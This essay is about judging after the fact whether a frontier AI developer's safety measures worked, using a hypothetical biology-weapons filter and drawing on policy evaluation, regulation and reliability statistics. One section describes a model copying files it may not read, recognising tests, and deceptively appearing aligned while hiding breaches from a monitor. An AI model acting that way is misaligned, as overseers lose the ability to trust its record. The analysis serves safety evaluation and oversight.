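# Judging whether a frontier AI model's safety measures worked: measured outcomes and expert review

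## What is being judged, and three ways to judge it

Ex post evaluation means judging what a measure has achieved once it is in place. Governments use it to assess subsidies, school reforms and energy programmes. Companies that build the most capable AI models now use measures to prevent misuse and accidents, and eventually a regulator, a customer or the company itself has to find out whether those measures worked.

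In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a general-purpose model that can answer detailed questions about laboratory biology. The release includes a filter, a second, smaller model that checks each request and draft answer and is meant to block any exchange that would help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, the filter has blocked 40,000 exchanges, nobody knows of an attack involving the model, and some vaccine researchers complain that they cannot get answers to ordinary questions. A regulator now asks whether the filter worked.

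The model in this case is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The filter is a safeguard, which is a technical safety measure on a model in use. "Safety measure" is a wider term for anything a developer does to reduce harm from a model, including training it to decline certain requests, monitoring its users, limiting who gets access, protecting the model's files from theft, and writing rules about what staff may do with it. A filter is easier to judge than most of these because the developer can test the model with and without it and compare the results.

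In AI, "evaluation" usually means a test. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) defines AI evaluations as techniques for testing systems across tasks to learn how they behave and what they can do, and includes tests of how well safeguards work. Specialists who spend a week trying to get weapons advice past the filter are doing this kind of evaluation, and they learn whether the filter stops the attempts they thought of. The regulator wants to know what the filter did over a whole year, against people no tester selected, and the week of testing is only one piece of evidence about that. In the study of government, the older sense of the word is backward-looking. The political scientist Evert Vedung, in *Public Policy and Program Evaluation* (1997), treats evaluation as a retrospective assessment of how officials carried out a measure, what they produced and what came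 of it, meant to improve later decisions.

Saying that the filter achieved something means comparing what happened that year with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the filter. Vedung (2022), in *Modelos de evaluación de programas y políticas públicas*, a Spanish edition of two chapters from the textbook, gives a very old example of such a comparison from the Book of Daniel. A courtier of Nebuchadnezzar tests whether a special diet affects four young Jews by comparing them with Babylonian youths. The regulator has no such comparison group, at least to begin with, because the filter applied to every user of the model.

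The regulator does have risk reports and safety cases. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something a reader can check. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyber attacks, one of the last steps turns a claim about what the model can do into a claim about its result on a particular test in a particular set-up. A model's test result can differ from its real ability, so the template also requires an assessment of whether the test was adequate, and more effort to draw out the model's abilities where the feared attacker is sophisticated. A safety case argues that the system will be safe enough in the future. Proof that last year's filter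 worked would strengthen that argument, but even a well-built safety case does not prove that the filter worked.

The regulator will probably want outside experts to read such documents, which raises a concern about capture. Capture occurs when a reviewer's or regulator's judgement shifts towards the interests of those it judges, and it can happen even without bribery.

### Carried out, effective, acceptable

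"Did the safety measures work?" can mean at least three things, and a true answer to one may mislead someone who meant another.

The regulator may be asking whether the developer carried the measure out. This includes whether the filter ran in every product and every language all year, and whether staff exempted any customers. The regulator can mostly find this out from logs and settings. Suppose engineers left the filter off for business customers during the first two months. If dangerous advice got out in those months, the leak is evidence about the roll-out but hardly any evidence about the filter's design. Vedung criticises the simplest kind of evaluation for treating how a programme is carried out as a black box, so that when the programme falls short, the evaluator cannot say why.

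Or the regulator may be asking whether the filter reduced the number of people who got serious help towards a weapon, compared with the counterfactual year. The 40,000 blocks show only that the filter was running and found things to block. Some of the blocked users were students, some were testing its limits, and some had asked harmless questions about yoghurt cultures. A capable attacker may have rephrased the request until it passed, or gone to a different model.

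Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a further question, separate from how much effect a safety measure had. A filter that stops nine dangerous exchanges in ten has a large effect, yet the risk from the tenth may be intolerable. The remaining risk may also be tolerable when a filter has no effect on attacks, because the model knows too little biology to help anybody. Measurement can inform this judgement but can't settle it. Vedung argues that no study of a public programme, however scientific, can show how to balance efficiency against values such as legal equality and openness, and that this takes public debate and, in the end, majority decisions. How much risk of a man-made epidemic a society should accept seems to be a question of the same kind, and neither the developer nor a panel of biologists has a special right to answer it.

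Published safety policies can also lead readers to confuse what a developer promises with what it achieved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades such policies point by point. One provider's policy scored 0% for outside vetting of its test methods and 0% for outside replication of its tests, because it mentioned neither. It scored 10% on monitoring overall. On one part of that, a detailed description of the method, it scored 25% because the provider accepted that safeguards must have proved effective and that continuous monitoring should verify this, but gave too little detail on how. These scores rate the written policy, and a developer's safeguards may work much better or worse than its policy suggests.

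### Effectiveness models

Vedung sorts evaluation models into three families by their "organiser", the basic question from which an evaluation starts. Effectiveness models assess results without regard to cost, economic models compare results with cost, and professional models specify who should do the judging. He leaves aside procedural models, which check things like legality and equal treatment. Swedish has a single word for effectiveness and efficiency, and Vedung warns readers to keep the two apart because effectiveness, as he uses the term, does not take cost into account.

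In goal attainment, the classic effectiveness model, the evaluator first works out what a programme's goals mean and makes them measurable, then measures how far they have been met, and then estimates how much the programme helped or hindered. Vedung's example is a 1978 Swedish plan to cut the annual energy use of existing buildings by about 35 terawatt-hours, or roughly 30%, by 1988. An evaluator could wait until 1989, compare the figures, and then investigate whether the state's insulation grants or something else had caused the drop.

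Judging by goal attainment therefore requires a definite goal, a date, a measurement and a way to separate the programme's effect from other causes. The filter has almost none of these. "Reduce the risk of biological weapons" sets no quantity or deadline, and the obvious things to count are poor proxies for the harm. The developer probably also wants the model to be useful to scientists, but has not said how much usefulness it would give up for how much safety. Vedung describes the same problem in Swedish forestry rules, which call for sustained timber production along with due attention to wildlife, recreation and the landscape, but assign no weights to them. An evaluator who supplies the missing weights is deciding how much each goal should matter rather than measuring whether the goals were met.

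A further weakness is that when success means meeting stated goals, one can raise it by lowering the goals, as *Evaluation*, a working paper for a Swedish government institute, points out (Calidoni-Lundberg, 2006). A developer that promised only to block requests that mention pathogens on a set list could report near-perfect success. This weakness matters more for companies than for parliaments. Vedung defends judging programmes by their goals mainly on democratic grounds, arguing that a public programme's goals deserve respect because elected representatives adopted them openly, under rules, and that citizens are entitled to know whether they got what they were promised. A company's goals for its own filter have no such standing, so this defence applies to AI only where a legislature or regulator has set the goal.

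Vedung himself thinks the worst fault of goal attainment is that it misses whatever happens outside the target area. An evaluator who judged Columbus by his instructions would record that he failed to reach India. The side-effects model keeps the goals as its starting point and adds the rest. It asks what else the programme did, and it needs an evaluator willing to look where nobody planned for anything to happen. Vedung suggests starting with what opponents said when the measure was first proposed. His vocabulary transfers well to the filter:

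- The main effect is the intended one: would-be attackers get less help.
- A null effect is the absence of an expected one. Vedung's energy example is a subsidy paid to firms that would have made the improvement anyway; the filter's equivalent is a block on someone who was never going to build a weapon.
- A perverse effect runs against the purpose within the target area. The textbook case is the Maginot Line, which gave France a false sense of security. A developer so confident in its filter that it stopped watching for suspicious accounts could end up with more risk than before.
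- Side effects fall outside the target area and may be good or bad. The vaccine researchers' lost hours belong here.

The philosopher Michael Scriven went further and proposed goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator avoids learning a programme's goals in order to notice all of its effects. Vedung finds this useful for discovering unexpected effects but objects that it ignores the goals, which citizens have a right to see checked.

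The remaining effectiveness models start from the views of those affected. A client-oriented evaluation asks whether a programme meets the wishes of the people it serves, while a stakeholder evaluation consults everyone with an interest in it. Both need a defensible list of whom to ask, and Vedung complains that the stakeholder model gives no rule for drawing one up, so well-organised groups tend to get heard and vaguely affected ones do not. This imbalance is severe for the filter, because the researchers can describe every refused question, while the people whom a prevented attack would have killed don't know they are stakeholders. The evidence collected also needs discounting, because clients tend to exaggerate complaints in the hope of better service, opponents of a programme blame it for everything bad that follows, and supporters credit it with everything good. Later writers often put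 these models in a separate category, though this makes little difference to a regulator weighing the testimony. Calidoni-Lundberg calls them actor models, and *Citizens and Evaluation* (Bundi and Pattyn, 2022) uses a scheme of 22 models with a similar heading.

### Economic models

Economic models come in two sorts, productivity and efficiency. Productivity is output divided by input. Vedung illustrates it with Finnish municipal libraries, where researchers divided the number of books lent by the cost in marks. The ratio is easy to calculate once the books and the money have been counted, but it means little without a comparison to another year or another library. If the filter cost 2 million dollars to run for the year, its productivity was one blocked exchange for every 50 dollars.

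The libraries also show what is wrong with productivity as a measure. Only 30 to 50% of visitors borrowed books. Others came to read newspapers or listen to records, and a borrowed book may go back unopened. Productivity describes an institution's inner workings, so it can be high even when the output is useless. For example, a filter that blocked twice as many harmless questions at the same cost would double its productivity.

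Efficiency analysis puts the programme's effects where productivity puts its output. In a cost-benefit analysis both effects and costs are in money:

efficiency = value of the programme's effects ÷ cost

A cost-effectiveness analysis measures costs in money but leaves effects in their natural units, such as terawatt-hours saved or dangerous exchanges prevented, so the evaluator does not have to put a price on them. Vedung stresses that "effects" here means only what the programme caused, not what would have happened anyway. An efficiency analysis therefore needs everything that an effectiveness evaluation needs, including the comparison with the counterfactual, plus a full account of costs. If the regulator cannot say how many attacks a 2-million-dollar filter prevented, it cannot calculate the cost per attack prevented. Vedung also warns that decision-makers are too easily persuaded by the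 mathematical precision of economic models.

### Professional models

The best-known professional model is peer review, in which surgeons judge surgeons and professors judge professors. Unlike the other models, it specifies only who should evaluate, and leaves the reviewers to choose the questions, the criteria and the standard for good work. A panel reviewing the filter could take up any of the regulator's three questions. It might check the logs, try to break the filter and judge how much the filter would hinder a competent attacker. Its members could offer an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but they would have no more authority on that question than other citizens.

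According to Vedung, governments turn to peer review when the goals are so complex and the techniques so difficult that officials prefer to leave both to trained professionals. That describes frontier AI fairly well. Peer review needs reviewers who are independent of the people under review and know the field, preferably better than those people do. Vedung tests independence in practical ways, for example by asking whether the reviewer has done research in the area with the people under review. He also sees an important difference between reviews where those people helped pick the reviewers and reviews where they had no say. Reviewers also need papers to read, people to question, and enough time to do both.

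Even with all this, the results are often uncertain. Two teams reviewing the same work frequently apply different criteria and reach different conclusions. Vedung nevertheless judges that peer review is probably the best method available for assessing quality in technically complex fields, and he recommends combining evaluation models, since each gives only a partial answer. Combining them would suit the regulator well if it could use counts of outcomes to correct the experts and rely on the experts for what nobody can count. Both are difficult with frontier models, because the gravest harms are too rare or too well hidden to count, and the people able to judge without counts often depend on the developer for access or money.

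## Stating the goal and choosing what to measure

The goal of "no catastrophic misuse" is uncontroversial but too vague to check. It doesn't specify how much harm makes a catastrophe, whose misuse counts, how much help from the model is too much, or over what period the regulator should judge the developer. An evaluator who doesn't settle these questions in advance will end up answering them while looking at the results.

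Older industries state some of their safety goals as numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to install a filter, but not to determine how well the filter has to work.

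The wording of these thresholds is still a useful start. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, quotes the biology threshold from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model crosses it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This wording specifies an attacker, a harm and a baseline, and lacks only a quantity and a date. With those added, the goal for the biology filter might be that, in the year after release, no more than one in twenty people with basic scientific training who try to get weapons help from the model obtain anything they could not have found with the tools of 2021. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and a real one would have to be decided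 publicly, like any acceptable level of risk.

### From the filter to the harm

Several steps lie between switching the filter on and preventing an attack. The regulation scholar Susan Dudley describes a similar chain for environmental rules, in which a rule is designed and enforced, behaviour changes, exposure falls and health improves. The filter's chain has four links, each with its own indicator.

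| Link | Indicator | How hard it is to measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer installs the filter | Share of exchanges that passed through it | Easy: the logs show it | Whether the filter recognises danger |
| Filter blocks a dangerous request | Share of dangerous exchanges blocked, from test requests and a hand-checked sample of traffic | Moderate: needs weeks of expert time | Whether the attacker rephrased the request or went elsewhere |
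| Block delays or stops the attacker | Share of recruited testers who never get a usable answer, and hours the others needed | Hard: slow and expensive | Whether real attackers behave like testers |
| An attack does not happen | Number of attacks, against the number expected without the filter | Close to impossible: attacks are rare and secret, and the expected number is a guess | Very little, if anyone could measure it |

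Indicators further from the harm are easier to measure, but a good value is weaker evidence that the harm was prevented. Suppose the goal is to keep people from getting dangerous help, and a filter blocks 95% of dangerous exchanges. If an attacker tries ten times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the filter stops about 60% of such attackers. If half of those then get the same help from another company's model, the filter has kept only about 30% of attackers from getting it. Real attempts are not independent, since a phrasing that fails once will often fail again and one that works may keep working, so the true share of attackers stopped could be higher or lower.

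Measurements of the early links, such as whether a filter was on, can show that a safeguard failed, but not that it succeeded. If the filter was off in one product, it cannot have stopped anyone there. A regulator short of money should probably check these links first.

### Indicators and research designs

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has developed a framework for evaluating regulation in which the evaluator chooses indicators of the outcome that matters and a research design that can show whether the rule caused any change in them. A short account in The Regulatory Review advises choosing indicators of the ultimate problem whenever possible. Among these, it ranks net benefits first, then cost-effectiveness when the benefits cannot be given a monetary value, then separate impacts, such as effects on health or security.

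For the filter, the regulator will usually choose the last of these, and even then will have to measure the attacker's progress because attacks themselves are so rare. That measure is still far from the ultimate problem, but much closer to it than a count of blocked exchanges.

The framework's preferred research design is a randomised experiment. Where that is impossible, evaluators can use statistics to separate the rule's effect from other influences, or compare carefully matched cases. Without such a design, an indicator can show a change but not its cause. For example, if dangerous requests fall by a third after the filter goes live, attackers may have given up or moved to a rival model released the same month.

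A developer should choose the study design before release, while it can still create a comparison. Dudley suggests building variation into a rule through pilots, different compliance thresholds or different starting dates. A developer that switches a filter on everywhere on the same day can no longer compare places with and without it. It could instead introduce a stricter version of an existing filter in one region a month before the others. The existing filter would stay on everywhere, since leaving a region without any protection against weapons requests would be hard to defend.

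### Rules for outcomes that nobody can measure

Regulators faced the problem of unmeasurable outcomes long before AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule specifies what a firm must do, such as run a particular filter. A performance-based rule specifies the result, such as no more than one tester in twenty getting past the safeguards, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify its hazards, plan how to control them, keep records and correct what goes wrong.

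Performance-based rules let each firm find its own cheapest method, but they work only if the government can measure the result or a closely related proxy at reasonable cost. Technology-based rules suit similar firms that change slowly. Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for management-based rules when results are hard to measure and firms are varied or change quickly.

US meat inspectors, for example, used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry firms to find every point in their process where they could control a hazard, set their own limit at each point, monitor it, and record what they did when something exceeded the limit.

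Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the argument to AI. The outputs of concern may be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor, and general-purpose models have too many uses for a single design rule. They still accept performance tests for narrow systems, such as AI-assisted brakes in a car. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, takes a largely management-based approach, requiring large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

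What the regulator gives up is any assurance about the result. A firm can follow its plan to the letter and the harm can still occur. Coglianese and Lazer describe other costs too:

- Firms may treat planning as a paper exercise, or write plans that minimise their own costs. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to make plans but does not require them to carry the plans out.
- Nobody can say exactly what good management is. Vague rules make enforcement arbitrary and give captured inspectors room to favour the firm, while detailed rules remove the flexibility that justified the approach.
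- Inspectors have to understand the plans. A 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate them.

Management-based rules have nevertheless worked in some fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in US states with planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food firms had to plan for safety. Researchers could eventually count these outcomes because there were many plants and many sick people. No such count exists for AI-assisted biological attacks, so the studies apply to that risk only by analogy.

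In addition to requiring plans, the Department of Agriculture set limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, even though laboratories can test only a few samples and meat sometimes ships before the results arrive. An AI regulator could similarly require a plan and periodically test how many recruited attackers get past the filter.

### How indicators mislead

An indicator may fail to represent the harm. For example, the number of blocked exchanges rises whenever the product gains users. Capability thresholds have a subtler version of this problem because they use a model's ability as a proxy for risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are and what other resources they have.

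The choice of baseline can also mislead. Many developers assess marginal risk, the extra risk compared with a reference point, but they use different reference points, including human performance, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If each of five successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks tolerable, but total risk rises by 61%. Comparing each model with a fixed reference, such as the tools available in 2021, would show the cumulative increase.

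Rewarding developers for a good score also tends to make the score a worse measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a regulator rewards a high block rate on a known set of test requests, the developer can train the filter on that set or make it so broad that it refuses most biology questions. Engineers may do either without meaning to deceive anyone, because they were told to raise the block rate. Ziosi and colleagues report the same worry about legal categories for AI systems, where companies may exploit thresholds and definitions to reduce their obligations. To limit the problem with the filter, an outside body can write new test requests for every check, and the regulator can pair the block rate with a measure that worsens when the filter blocks too much, such as the share of legitimate researchers' questions it refuses.

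Even a sound indicator is misleading if the evaluator picks it after seeing the results. Just as an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, an evaluator who checks more indicators is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. If ten independent indicators each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. A developer that reports only that one is reporting a true result, but it doesn't show that the safety measures worked. Choosing the baseline, the time period or the definition of a "dangerous" request after seeing the results causes the same problem.

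### A model that acts against its developer's intentions

Some safety measures target the model's own conduct. A company that lets a model carry out software tasks unattended does not want it to act against the company's intentions, for example by copying files it has no permission to read. This goal is harder to check because nobody has listed all the company's intentions. Developers write detailed specifications of how their models should behave, and an evaluator can count breaches, but the count will miss misconduct that the specification's authors did not foresee.

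The causal chain is similar to the filter's. The developer trains the model to respect limits and installs a monitor, a program that watches what the model does. The model then attempts fewer forbidden actions, the monitor catches those the model still attempts, and staff stop them before they cause damage. The matching indicators are the share of actions the monitor sees, the number of breaches per million tasks, the share of planted breaches the monitor catches, and the damage done. If the monitor catches 60% of planted breaches and staff confirm six real ones in a million tasks, a first estimate of the true number is ten, assuming real breaches are as easy to spot as planted ones.

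That assumption may well be false. An attacker does not usually know how an evaluator counts blocked requests, but a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. METR lists deceptive alignment among the risks that some developers evaluate. A deceptively aligned model appears to share its developer's aims while monitored but secretly pursues others. Fewer recorded breaches could then mean that the model behaves better or that it hides breaches better, and the monitor's log cannot show which. Coglianese and Crum distinguish a badly trained dog from one that refuses to obey its handler. More training might correct a model like the first dog but teach a model like the second to avoid the monitor.

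### Writing the test down before release

Much of this trouble is avoidable if the developer commits itself before the model goes out. For the biology filter, a page would be enough:

1. **Indicator.** The share of 100 recruited testers with basic scientific training who obtain a usable answer within 40 hours, with biologists from outside the company deciding what is usable. A second indicator is the share of real vaccine researchers' questions that the filter refuses.
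2. **Threshold.** No more than 5 testers in 100, and no more than 2% of the researchers' questions.
3. **Date.** Twelve months after release, and again after any major change to the model or the filter.
4. **Failure.** Either figure over its threshold, the filter off in any product for more than a day, or no result by the date.

The numbers are illustrative. A missing result counts as a failure because a developer could otherwise avoid bad news by not measuring. The page should also name the baseline and the research design. The developer should deposit the page with someone who can later prove that nobody has edited it.

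Published developer policies only partly state the goal and what to measure. Of the twelve companies in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine had capability thresholds, nine stated when or how often they would test, and nine described conditions for halting deployment. METR found nine elements in common, but a target for what safeguards should achieve after release was not among them. The policies were vague on that point. OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic's were meant to bring it to "acceptable levels". Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. Few policies covered a model's own misconduct, though Google DeepMind's listed misalignment and those of Naver and xAI listed loss of control.

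All twelve policies also provided for their own revision, so the 2025 wording may no longer apply. Revision is reasonable in a young field, but a developer that can change a threshold after a bad result has not really committed to that threshold. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still found that developers mostly expressed acceptable risk in terms of capabilities rather than the likelihood and severity of harm.

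The consequences a policy states can also be weak. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the April 2025 version of the framework required and which it only permitted. They concluded that it requested some evaluations but required none. Hardly any voluntary document could meet their standard, but one of their findings comes directly from the framework's text. OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisory group, with a board committee overseeing the decision. Under such a policy, a failed check leads to a discussion with no fixed result.

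Law could make these commitments firmer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, though it defines the tiers mainly by capabilities. California requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes precise promises legally binding but also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

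## Working out what an absence of harm shows

A year after release, the regulator knows of no attack that involved the biology model. This is evidence that the filter works, but how strong it is depends on how often an unsafe model would have caused harm in that time and on whether anyone would have noticed. The developer overstates this evidence by calling it proof.

### The rule of three

Suppose 300 recruited testers each try once to get weapons advice past the filter, and the filter stops all of them. The chance p that a single try gets through could still be above zero. If the tries are independent and p is the same for each, the chance that the filter stops all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

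(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This result is called the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for samples of more than 30 patients, so that readers would not take a published complication rate of zero to mean that an operation has no risk.

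The bound is a 95% bound because a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were any higher. The true rate may be far lower, so the bound is not a best estimate.

Developers can use the rule to decide how many testers to recruit. If the goal is that no more than 5% of attackers get through, 60 testers are enough, provided that all of them fail. With 20 testers, all failing, the true success rate could still be 14%. If four of 100 testers succeed, the observed rate is below the 5% threshold, but the true rate could be about 9%.

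A low bound can also allow many failures. If biologists check 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges out of 10 million and find nothing dangerous, the bound is 0.1%, or 10,000 exchanges.

Combining bounds causes the opposite error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when an evaluator combines several probabilities. Suppose ten products have each passed 300 trials. Adding their 1% bounds suggests that an attacker who tries every product once might have a 10% chance of getting through at least one. But the same trials can be grouped into 300 rounds that each test all ten products once. Since no round had a failure, the bound on that chance is about 1%.

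### Attackers who adapt

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the rule holds only for independent trials with a constant probability. Surgical patients come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since a complication in one patient does not usually make a complication in the next more likely. Attempts to attack a model fit them poorly, because attackers reuse phrasings that work and read each other's posts. The success rate may stay near zero for months and then jump when somebody publishes a method, so 300 failed attempts before that day are almost no evidence about attempts after it.

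Tests have a milder version of the problem. If ten testers make 30 tries each, and a tester who fails once tends to keep failing, the 300 tries may provide little more information than ten independent ones. Ten independent tries with no successes only put an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate.

Software engineers have long faced a related problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas mechanical parts often fail when an identifiable stress gets too high. An engineer can overload a beam to find its safety margin, but there is usually no equivalent test for a program. They also warn that test results predict performance in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. This is hard to ensure for an AI model's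 filter, because the most dangerous users deliberately try inputs unlike those tested.

An evaluator should count independent attackers or methods of attack rather than individual requests, and should give that count less weight whenever the developer changes the model or the filter. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. They add that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without trouble.

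### Five quiet weeks

The rule of three leaves out everything the evaluator knew beforehand. A Bayesian calculation includes that knowledge by starting from a prior, the probability the evaluator assigned before seeing the new evidence, and then revising it. Evaluators already reason this way informally. METR (2026), for example, wrote that it would be less confident in its conclusion about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not spent weeks in public use without incident.

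Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is unsafe. To keep the arithmetic simple, an unsafe model causes one visible catastrophe a year on average, at random times, and a safe model causes none. The chance that an unsafe model gets through t years without a catastrophe is then e^(−t). Five weeks is about 0.096 of a year, which gives a chance of about 91%, while a safe model gets through for certain. The revised probability that the model is unsafe is

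(0.10 × 0.91) ÷ (0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.092

So five quiet weeks lower the 10% to about 9.2%.

Suppose that an unsafe model would instead show ten visible lesser incidents a year, such as a user obtaining part of a dangerous protocol. It would have only a 38% chance of showing none in five weeks, and the same calculation lowers the 10% to about 4.1%. Expecting ten times as many events has the same effect as waiting ten times as long, so five weeks without a lesser incident are as strong evidence of safety as nearly a year without a catastrophe. This holds only if the lesser incidents separate unsafe models from safe ones.

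In practice, safe models also have minor incidents. If a safe model has two a year and an unsafe one has ten, five weeks without an incident would lower the probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 4.9%. A single incident in those weeks would instead raise it to about 20%. An evaluator who tracks minor incidents can learn that something is wrong before a catastrophe happens.

The starting figure affects the result more than the five weeks do. When catastrophes are the only visible events, a regulator who starts at 50% ends at about 48%, and a developer who starts at 1% ends at 0.9%, so they disagree almost as much as before. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for putting all available information into the prior, partly because different supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that deliberately cautious figures may backfire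 in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". For a frontier model, this means giving the reasons for the 10%, such as test results or the record of similar models, so that others can dispute them.

### What the aircraft and car industries found

Engineers who certify aircraft software face the same problem with more demanding numbers. The most quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

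t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

An observer who has no strong prior belief about a program's reliability, and has seen it run without failure, can give it an even chance of lasting as long again. This observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years, to claim an even chance of the program surviving another billion. A strong prior shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on the prior. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

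If someone applied the formula to an AI model five weeks after release, it would give an even chance of a catastrophe within the next five weeks. Almost everyone thinks the chance is lower, so their confidence must come from something other than five weeks without a catastrophe.

A developer's record of safe models is weaker evidence that its next model will be safe than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how far to trust a development method that has succeeded all n times it was used. With no other knowledge, the chance that the next product will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five safe models, that is 6/7, or about 86%. This estimate applies only if the next model is similar to the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is more capable, and if the earlier models were in fact safe. They may have seemed safe only because nobody had yet found out how to misuse them.

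In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion by calculating test times. If a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a single failure would take an average of more than 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appeared would not make testing practical. For one experimental program, they extrapolated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level of reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

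AI developers have one advantage here, because millions of people may use copies of a model at once and automated testers can send it requests day and night. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and acknowledged that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Such testing is then limited by how far the test equipment can be trusted, including the part that decides whether an answer is right. For the biology filter, a program that grades a million answers is of little use if it cannot recognise a working protocol. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

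The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles such cars must be driven to prove that they are safe, using American drivers in 2013 as the benchmark.

| What the cars must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
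| A rate no worse than the benchmark, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The figure of 275 million miles also comes from the rule of three, with each mile counted as a trial. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take about a seventieth of the miles.

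A decade later, Waymo (2026) reported that its taxis had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Differences this large take far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the table. Waymo says it does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

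Even this evidence has limits. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concerns that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that the data include few of the worst crashes. It also reports critics' calls for more evaluations independent of the company. But Waymo's researchers had a benchmark from police records and could measure exposure in miles. An evaluator of the biology filter has no such benchmark or measure of exposure, because nobody knows how many people try to build biological weapons in a normal year.

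### Learning from near misses

Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear regulators to calculate a rate from them, so regulators count precursors, which are less serious events that share causes with a serious accident and happen more often. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, though the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) traces the programme to a 1978 recommendation.

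NRC staff read plant operators' event reports and inspection reports, looking for events that could have led to severe core damage if more equipment had failed. They score each one. For an event such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow, given whatever else had failed. For a component that was out of order, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. Events that score at least one in a million count as precursors, and those that score at least one in a thousand count as significant precursors.

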